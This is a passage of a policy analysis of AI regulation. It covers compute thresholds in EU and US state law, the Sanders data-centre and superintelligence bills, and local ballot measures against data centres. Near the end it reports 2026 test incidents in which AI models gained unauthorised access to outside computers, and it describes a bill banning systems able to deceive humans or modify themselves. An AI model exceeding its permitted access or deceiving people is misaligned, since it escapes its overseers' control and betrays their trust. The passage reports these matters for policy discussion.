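Repealing Article 51 would require another EU regulation or an equivalent act. The Commission would have to propose it, since members of the European Parliament cannot introduce legislation. A majority in Parliament and at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, would then have to approve it. This procedure is more demanding than revoking an executive order, but the EU has already used it to amend the Act.

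The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Omnibus, a single law amending several others, on 19 November 2025. Under the original timetable, the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved the changes on 16 June. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July, six days before that date.

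The Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI built into regulated products by 12. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the EU did not roll back any rules already in force and added two new prohibitions. The threshold in Article 51 stayed at 10^25.

A legislature can therefore postpone a rule's effect without repealing it, which causes far less embarrassment. Duties that have not yet started are the easiest to postpone, because companies facing a deadline have good reason to ask for more time and nobody has begun to rely on the protection. Congress similarly postponed the first cuts under the Budget Control Act. One amendment gives drafters a reason to avoid a long gap between enactment and effect, though it cannot establish that rules are safe once they apply.

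### Three state laws with one number

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which the model is rewarded for good results).

A developer above the threshold has to publish a short report on each model it releases. If its annual revenue is over $500 million, it must also publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard for these documents. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage the risks,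 so a company could comply by describing modest precautions.

New York's law was broader at first. The version signed in December 2025, described in A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, covered models that required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models made by distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers amended the law in March 2026, before it took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California on which models it covers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also replaced the compute test for "large" developers with a revenue test.

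Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the same threshold and a new requirement that large developers undergo independent audits every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the law as the first in the country to require this. The text that one chamber passed, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also bars large developers from building or running a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement from January 2027. A developer lifts the prohibition by filing the statement and paying a fee.

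According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common state model is emerging from the three laws. Shared definitions make compliance cheaper, which gives companies less reason to fight each law separately. They also mean that all three states will have the wrong threshold if 10^26 turns out to be a mistake.

Each legislature can repeal its law by ordinary statute, and Congress could override all three. The California Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). That margin suggests that political support protects the law more than procedure does.

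### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C / g^t.

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years of threefold yearly improvement. The requirement would fall below the EU's threshold after little more than two years. Without any evasion by developers, the laws would stop covering a model that they covered when the legislature passed them.

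Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms are improving. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year.

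If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.8 a year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would still take 1.7 × 10^25 after three years, which is above the EU threshold. If it falls by a factor of 5.3 a year, the same capability would take only 6.7 × 10^23. Both rates are estimated mainly from how well models predict text, which may not track dangerous abilities. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that much of the measured gain came from methods that bring their gains at large scale. If so, small developers have gained less than the average suggests, and the thresholds may become outdated more slowly for them.

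Better hardware has the opposite effect, because cheaper operations let more companies train models above a fixed threshold. In 2024 the Commission put the cost of training a model at 10^25 FLOP in the tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies made such models. By June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 such models. A fixed threshold can therefore cover large, inefficient models while missing small ones that are just as capable.

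The states' revenue test spares smaller companies the heaviest duties, but it makes the second problem worse. A company with $100 million in revenue and a very efficient model could fall outside both tests. In a finding reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

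### What training compute leaves out

A model's ability also depends on inference compute, the computing power it uses when it answers. Answering takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which is the prediction part of the training formula, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. None of this adds to its training compute, so two models on the same side of a threshold can differ a great deal in ability when they are used, and an owner with enough chips can make a model more capable without training it further.

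Distillation is harder to deal with. Most of the computation goes into training the larger model, and the smaller one can acquire much of its ability with a fraction of that computation. New York's original $5 million clause was aimed at this, but California's definition has no such clause. The EU partly addresses it by counting the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which could cover the remaining cases if it notices them.

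Developers also calculate their own training compute, and outsiders usually do not know how many chips they ran or for how long. The Illinois audits would not catch every undercount, because only a company above the threshold has to hire an auditor. A company that wrongly put its total at 9 × 10^25 would have no auditor to correct it. The EU is better placed to check, because most providers of general-purpose models have to document their training compute whether or not they reach 10^25, and the Commission can ask for the records.

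Executive Order 14110 required the owners of large computing clusters, as well as developers, to report, so officials could have checked a developer's figures against the capacity of the machines it used. The states copied the order's 10^26 threshold but not its reporting rule for clusters.

### Who updates the number

The usual way to keep a threshold from becoming outdated is to let a designated body change it without a new statute. California and Illinois provide only for advice, and the threshold stays the same until the legislature changes it. California's Department of Technology can advise the legislature on which developers the law should cover. The Illinois bill requires a state agency to report each year from 2029 and recommend any changes it considers necessary.

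In the EU, Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. The Commission's power to amend the threshold runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97*.

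The Act requires the threshold to "reflect the state of the art" but does not specify whether it should rise or fall. The Commission said in 2024 that the threshold should continue to single out the most advanced models, which implies raising it as training runs grow. If the aim is instead to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as efficiency improves.

The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year. After three years, a threshold that began at 10^25 would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^26 to keep its place relative to the largest runs, but fall to 3.7 × 10^23 to keep covering the same ability. The first number is about 1,700 times the second. An official could defend either as an update, and the industry would have good reason to argue for the higher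 one.

The only attempt to update one of these triggers loosened it. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft of its permanent reporting rule kept the 10^26 threshold for models but raised the network speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so clusters with slower links would no longer have had to report (Akin, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, 2024). The change may have been sensible, since the most advanced clusters already used faster connections. But an agency under pressure could weaken a limit in the same way, through a technical adjustment that few people outside the industry would notice.

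A legislature could allow the agency only to lower the threshold. The agency then couldn't loosen the rule by raising it, but if it set the threshold too low, correcting the mistake would take a new statute. The legislature could also write a schedule into the law, so that the threshold fell by a factor of three every year without any official's decision. Starting from 10^26 operations, such a threshold would reach about 4 × 10^23 after five years. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on only 2 trillion tokens takes about twice that. If efficiency had improved more slowly than the schedule assumed, the law would by then cover many models far weaker than those it was written for, and their developers would join the campaign to repeal it.

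## The Sanders bills: a halt that lasts until conditions are met

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced two bills in 2026, neither of which is law. One would halt the construction of AI data centres, and the other would halt the training of advanced models. The work could resume only after Congress or a new federal department had acted. The EU and state laws, by contrast, let a developer that crosses the compute threshold keep working.

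### The data centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the first bill on 25 March 2026. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that supporters presented the bill as a way to buy time for federal safeguards. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the construction or upgrading of AI data centres could not "commence or proceed" from the day of enactment, so work on half-built sites would also have to stop.

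A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack (the cabinet that holds the computers) or a cooling system that brings liquid to the hardware. An inspector could apply this second test from the building plans without knowing what the computers do, but it would also cover a large scientific supercomputer that ran no AI. Connected sites under common control count as one, which makes it harder for a company to stay under the threshold by splitting up a project.

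Twenty megawatts is a low limit. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a site at that limit could power about 14,000 chips and perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks. But existing data centres could keep running under the bill, so developers could still train models at that scale and well above it. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power without capping its use. Its effect would depend heavily on whether replacing old chips with faster ones counts as "upgrading", another term the bill does not define.

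The moratorium would end only after Congress passed one or more laws that "ensure" that several conditions are met. The federal government must review and approve AI products before their release. Workers must share in the economic gains, and policies must prevent AI from displacing them. New data centres must not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities they affect must have the power to reject them. One of these laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium.

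A judge would struggle to decide whether a law "ensures" that AI benefits workers, but the last requirement makes that decision unnecessary, because the moratorium would stay in force until Congress expressly ended it by law. The requirement also prevents a company from arguing that some weaker AI law had ended the moratorium by implication. The list of conditions has almost no legal force, because a later Congress could end the moratorium with a one-sentence law that met none of them, and the later statute would prevail.

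The bill pairs the moratorium with an export ban. The Secretary of Commerce would have to forbid exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Few countries, if any, would qualify for exports at first, since the United States has not passed such laws itself. Even if Congress ended the moratorium, the ban would still apply to every country that had not passed comparable laws.

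The bill sets no fine or prison term for building in violation of it. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data centre's energy use, water use and jobs, which would help outsiders notice an unlawful expansion. But local governments issue most building permits, so the threat to withhold federal ones might not deter developers much. The government could probably ask a court to stop the work, although the bill does not provide for this. The export ban may have more force, because export law already carries prison terms of up to 20 years.

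### The pause on advanced models

The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day.

The pause applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but unless the bill makes an exception, developers could not retrain them to correct a dangerous fault.

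The Standard reports that the pause lasts until the department is fully staffed and has established the required safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the day of the announcement, describes a looser condition. The regulator has to be "up and running", with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A department can be up and running with a third of its posts vacant, and few large agencies ever fill every post. If the statute required full staffing without defining it, the pause could continue for years after the rules were in place.

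Even after the pause ended, developers would have to submit plans to the department before development and obtain its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The general halt would be replaced by a separate halt for each model, lasting until the department approved that model.

The ban on superintelligence has no condition that would end it. The September summary defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors had narrowed this definition by the time they introduced the legislation. The press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* refers to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.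 The new wording would not cover a system that only matched human performance.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Current chatbots can already write convincing lies, so the ban could cover products now on sale, depending on how strictly the statute and the department's rules define deception. The precursor ban could therefore affect developers sooner than the ban on superintelligence itself.

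Unlike the data centre bill, this one has severe penalties. People who recklessly breach certain provisions could receive fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, The Standard reports. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a forced dissolution in which the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. A government might hesitate to dissolve a company that thousands of customers relied on, much as Congress never let the oversized pay-as-you-go cuts take effect. The prison terms are a more credible threat, because prosecutors could charge one executive without closing the company.

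Both bills went to committee. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and that the bills were still in committee afterward. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, then called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. Even with a majority in both houses, they would need enough votes to end debate in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

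### When inaction favours restriction

American drug law shows the effect of changing a default. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Congress changed the default in 1962, and a company now has to wait until the agency approves the drug, however long that takes. As a result, a slow or timid regulator now keeps drugs off the market instead of letting them through.

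Today, those who want to restrict AI have to get a statute through Congress and past the President. If either Sanders bill became law, those who wanted to lift the halt would have to pass a statute instead. Forty-one senators could normally block repeal, and if the President supported the halt and vetoed repeal, 34 would be enough to sustain the veto. The coalition that passed the law could therefore keep it in force even after losing its majorities in both houses.

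State moratoriums on nuclear power have tested this design for longer. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). No such approval came, and the moratorium was still in force in 2025. Wisconsin adopted a similar condition in the 1980s but repealed it by ordinary statute in 2016, when the country still had no permanent repository for high-level waste.

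The two states show that the wording of the condition does little to determine how long a halt lasts. A halt can last for decades if its condition is never met, but legislators can also end it without the condition being met if enough of them want new plants. Nuclear plants were also expensive and had lost much of their political support, so opponents of the California law lost less from it than AI companies would lose from a halt on AI.

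The data centre bill's findings quote an even more demanding condition. It comes from an appeal by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition on superintelligence "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that its development will be safe, together with strong public support. Nobody has the job of certifying that either requirement has been met. Sanders's bills avoid this problem by tying the end of the halt to acts of Congress or of a department, which are easy to verify. But this means the halt can end without a direct test of safety. Congress can pass a bad law, or a department can fill its posts and issue weak rules, without reducing the danger.

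### Who controls the exit

The President and the Senate would hold most of the power to end the pause on advanced models. A cabinet department needs a secretary, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and money from Congress. If any of them delayed, the pause would continue. Unlike the vacancies on the Medicare board, which restricted no one, vacancies in this department would keep the largest AI developers from training new models.

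Senators have used confirmations in this way before. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, and in 2011 a group of 44 Republican senators announced that they would not confirm a director until Congress had weakened the agency. The bureau had no confirmed director until July 2013. The vacancy served those senators, who wanted less regulation, because the bureau could not use all of its powers without a director. Under the Sanders pause, opponents of regulation would want the posts filled quickly, and a minority that wanted no AI development at all would have the motive to obstruct confirmations.

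An administration that disliked the pause could instead rush to end it by transferring staff from existing agencies, declaring the department complete and adopting minimal rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened in January 2003, two months after President Bush signed the law creating it, largely by absorbing existing agencies. Issuing rules normally takes longer, because an agency has to publish a draft and consider public comments, but it can be done within a year or two. The secretary could also use the annual adjustment to raise the compute threshold until few models remained above it.

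A delay in appointing the department's secretary would gradually weaken the pause. The threshold would need regular lowering as algorithms improved, and nobody would be in office to lower it until the department had a secretary. The pause would stay in force but cover less and less of what it was meant to stop.

Courts could correct only some of this. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can order an agency to take an action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court confined this power to specific acts that the law requires. A developer might get an order requiring an agency to issue overdue rules, especially if the statute set a deadline. No judge would order the Senate to confirm a secretary.

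A President can also leave a self-executing ban unenforced. In 2024 Congress banned app stores and hosting companies from supporting the video app TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. The date passed without a sale. On 20 January President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he extended that instruction several times. The ban remained law, with an automatic trigger and large fines, but TikTok stayed in use. A law pausing AI could let states or private citizens sue violators, so that enforcement would not depend on the executive alone.

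Repeal is still the simplest way to end either halt, and Congress could attach it to a funding bill, as it did with most of its budget waivers. Both halts, like the Swiss levy, would continue without a yearly bill, but they would also stop some of the world's richest companies from developing their main product, which the levy never did.

### Testing duties and stop orders

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a milder rule a year earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1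 million a day.

To comply, a developer has to take part and supply the materials, but the bill does not require the system to pass the tests. A model with alarming test results could go on sale the next day if its developer had cooperated. The bill is therefore more a source of evidence for later decisions than a halt. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework to Congress, and the programme would develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

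The defaults also differ from those in the Sanders bills. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Without one, the 10^26 threshold would stay, even if it became outdated. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the duty to take part would then have no effect.

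| Measure | What it stops | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | Building and upgrading AI data centres | The halt continues |
| Pause on advanced AI | Work on covered models, and their release | The halt continues |
| Ban on superintelligence | Its development and deployment | The ban continues |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deployment by developers that do not cooperate | The programme ends after seven years |

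The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could unintentionally halt deployment in its early months. If the department missed the 90-day deadline, developers would have to take part in a programme that did not exist. Read literally, the bill would then bar anyone from deploying a covered system. A court would more likely hold that developers cannot breach a duty that nobody could perform, but a transitional clause would easily settle the matter.

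The proposed AI Kill Switch Act relies on an official's order. This suits an emergency involving one system, because the official can stop that system and leave the rest of the industry alone. However, like the 1938 drug law, the act permits by default, so systems keep running until an official gives the order. The official would have to give it under pressure from the company, with incomplete evidence, and perhaps within hours. The European Commission's power to order a recall has the same weakness.

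An order that comes too late could lead to deaths, while a halt that lasts too long delays any benefits the technology would have brought. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely and irreversible will accept a long pause to avoid it, even if the pause may prove unnecessary, but those who doubt the catastrophe and expect AI to speed up medical research will think the pause causes avoidable deaths. The choice between the designs depends mainly on this disagreement, which can't be resolved by changing the wording of a bill.

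### Challenges in court

Neither Sanders bill is law, so no court has ruled on either, and the likely arguments come from older cases. Developers would be in a better position to sue than the physician who challenged the Medicare board, because both halts would start costing companies money immediately.

The First Amendment argument is stronger against limits on release than against limits on training. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits model weights less well because people cannot read them, but a model's answers look more like speech. If judges treated releasing a model as protected expression, requiring approval first would be a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. The Supreme Court held in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965)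 that a film-licensing board had to decide quickly and that the censor, rather than the exhibitor, had to go to court. A pause with no final date would fail that standard if it applied.

A compute threshold is easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge because it applies whatever the model is for. Under the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may regulate conduct that includes an element of speech if it pursues an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. The Supreme Court used a similar standard in January 2025 when it upheld the TikTok law. A ban on systems able to "deceive humans" is more vulnerable to challenge because a regulator would have to judge what the system said. The data centre bill is the least vulnerable because it restricts construction.

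Administrative law would matter most after the pause, when the department began to issue rules and refuse approvals. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they would decide for themselves what "human cognitive performance" covers. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic importance. A statute that itself orders the pause and sets the first threshold would provide that authority for both. The department would still have to give reasons for each change to the threshold. Congress would also need to decide in advance whether the pause would return if a court struck down the rules that had ended it.

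Companies might also challenge state moratoriums under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take property or liberty without due process. Against an act of Congress they would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which contains the same guarantee and requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around a lake was not automatically a taking, but added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special scepticism. The owner of a half-built data centre would therefore have a serious claim against a halt with no end date. If the owner won, the usual remedy would be compensation from the government, and the moratorium could continue.

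The criminal penalties raise a separate due process problem. A criminal law must let people know what it forbids, but scientists disagree about how to compare a model with human cognition. An engineer can calculate whether a training run will reach 10^25 operations, but may not know beforehand whether the resulting system will exceed people "across most domains". The recklessness requirement would reduce this problem, because prosecutors would have to show that the engineer knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

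### Competition with China and trust in the regulator

Critics warn that slowing American development would weaken the country's competitiveness, and President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". If Chinese developers kept working through an American pause, the United States could lose its lead and the world would still face the danger. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

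The sponsors' answer is to seek such an agreement during the pause. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on a worldwide ban and would make export controls part of that policy. This protects the United States only to the extent that other countries agree or depend on American chips. The data centre bill also cites support selectively. Its findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a slowdown and record that both made this conditional on other countries slowing down too, but the moratorium contains no such condition.

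Some people who share the sponsors' fears still reject the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Congress could answer part of Marcus's objection by making the ban end on a fixed date unless renewed, although development could then resume if Congress did nothing.

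Blaze Media's *Bern notice* questions whether Washington could run such a regulator. It cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak but concedes that these do not prove an AI agency would fail. Its argument about politics is more persuasive. Under this bill, a cabinet secretary who serves the President would decide which companies could develop and release their most valuable products. An administration could approve its allies' models quickly and leave a critic's application pending. Deadlines and published reasons would reduce that risk, but allowing a model's release automatically when a deadline passed would restore the weakness of the 1938 drug law.

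Casar replies that the bill would leave less advanced AI alone, and he has spoken warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. He also argues that letting companies set safeguards by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders told reporters that if the companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. His office points to incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests. Those incidents support stricter control of how companies test their models, but they are weaker evidence that every training run above 10^25 operations, the pause's threshold, is dangerous.

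The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

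## Local votes against data centres, and laws that protect computing from regulation

The Sanders moratorium on data centres is still a bill, but voters in dozens of American towns have already adopted their own limits. Communities in ten states voted on the subject on 3 November 2026, and the side that wanted limits won all but one of the votes. Many of the resulting rules are harder to repeal than an ordinary local law. Supporters of the industry have used similar legal methods to make computing harder to regulate.

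### What the voters decided

Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported an early tally of 45 measures from *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker run by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. By early the morning after the election, 33 restrictions had passed, six more measures were heading the same way and five places had posted no votes. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later put the number of restrictive results at 44, apparently from the same tracker. Redbud counts a "no" to a pro-data-centre question as a vote to restrict, so a restriction listed as "passed" may be a pro-data-centre measure that voters rejected.

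Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 measures on data centres for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large industrial projects.

The 40 wins differ greatly in force. Seventeen were bans, of which five covered all data centres and twelve covered most or only the large ones. Three Maine towns adopted six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 were advisory questions with no legal effect. The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the result, since bans passed in only five states.

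More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article also cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, a well-funded industry lost to a scattered majority, which seldom happened with the budget rules. The difference may be that these voters expected to live next to the data centres.

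### Three measures in detail

Monterey Park, a city in Los Angeles County, voted five months before the others. Its council had already banned data centres by ordinance, Governing reports, and then put a ban to voters as Measure NDC. The measure's text is attached to Resolution No. 2026-R6, which the council adopted alongside the resolution calling the election, the City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2026-R5* (2026). The measure prohibits any building, or dedicated space within a building, that houses "a large group of networked computer systems" for remote storage or processing, but does not specify how many computers make a large group. An earlier draft covered only projects of an acre or more, and the council removed that limit, according to CALÓ News' *Monterey Park City Council Meeting (March 4)*. The ban was to take effect ten days after the council certified the result, and it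 lasts "until ended by voters". The measure passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

Ottawa, Kansas, chose a narrower rule that bans building data centres of more than 25 megawatts within the city limits for ten years. O'Shea Becker, in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*, reports that residents gathered enough signatures on a petition, the city commission didn't act on it, and two residents sued. In October a judge ruled that the voters would decide, and about 72 per cent of them approved the ban. The Kansas cities of Edgerton, El Dorado and Emporia went to court first and sued residents over their petitions, according to KCUR's *Kansans fear impacts of data centers despite promise of economic benefits* (2026).

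The charter of Grove City, Ohio, now requires a citywide vote on any development that covers 50 acres or more, draws more than 20 megawatts at peak, or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Crossing a threshold leads only to a vote, which makes the measure milder than the outright bans elsewhere in Ohio. It passed with 54.6 per cent, while the bans won between 61 and 82 per cent, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

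### Why a council cannot simply repeal them

A city council can normally repeal its own ordinance by majority vote. But under the California rule reproduced in Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9217*, only another popular vote can repeal or amend an ordinance that voters adopted, unless the ordinance provides otherwise. The rule also covers ordinances that a council put to the voters. Monterey Park's five-member council wrote Measure NDC and placed it on the ballot, and because voters approved it, later councils cannot repeal or amend it on their own.

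Congress cannot bind later Congresses to procedural rules, because each new Congress judges its own procedure. But a city council is subject to state law, which a court can enforce against it. In *Starr v. Chaparro* (2022), a dispute about term limits for council members, the California Court of Appeal ruled against a city whose council had passed an ordinance that denied voters their rights under the elections code.

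In Kansas, only voters can repeal or amend a voter-made ordinance during its first ten years, after which the city's governing body may do so too. The ban in Ottawa, Kansas, also lasts ten years, so the city commission cannot repeal it before it expires. Many of the Ohio measures are amendments to city charters, which work like local constitutions. Under *Article XVIII, Section 9* of the Ohio Constitution, a charter amendment goes to the voters after either a petition signed by 10 per cent of them or a two-thirds vote of the council. An amendment can be removed through the same process, since the Ohio Supreme Court held in *Reutner v. City of Cleveland* (1923) that the power to amend a charter includes the power to strike provisions from it.

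| Kind of local law | Who can repeal it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary council ordinance | The council, at any time |
| Kansas ordinance adopted by voters | Voters only for ten years, then the council as well |
| California ordinance adopted by voters | Voters only, unless the ordinance says otherwise |
| Ohio charter amendment | Voters only, after a petition or a two-thirds council vote |

Officials also have personal reasons to leave these rules alone. On the same day, voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners, and voters in Urbana recalled their mayor.

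The protection also makes a badly chosen number hard to correct. Many of the measures use a figure of 25 megawatts, and critics cited in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) say it is hard to measure and based on outdated data about the size of a typical facility. Even a council that agreed with the critics could not change the figure without another election. A state legislature has more freedom, because cities get most of their powers from the state. It can often override a local ban by statute, although some state constitutions, including Ohio's, limit this.

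### The state-wide attempts

No state constitutional amendment restricting data centres reached the ballot in 2026. The closest attempt was in Ohio, where the campaign group Conserve Ohio proposed banning data centres with a total demand above 25 megawatts. It needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. On 22 June the group said it would aim for the 2027 ballot instead, Ballotpedia News (2026) reports, and it was still collecting signatures in November. If voters approve the amendment, neither the legislature nor the governor could lift the ban without another vote.

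Californians voted state-wide on Proposition 45, which would have changed environmental review for housing, transport, energy and broadband projects. Opponents said it would speed up data centres too. The California Chamber of Commerce, which sponsored the measure, denied that data centres could use it to bypass review. A week after the election it was heading for defeat, according to KALW's *State voters appear to reject ballot measure* (2026).

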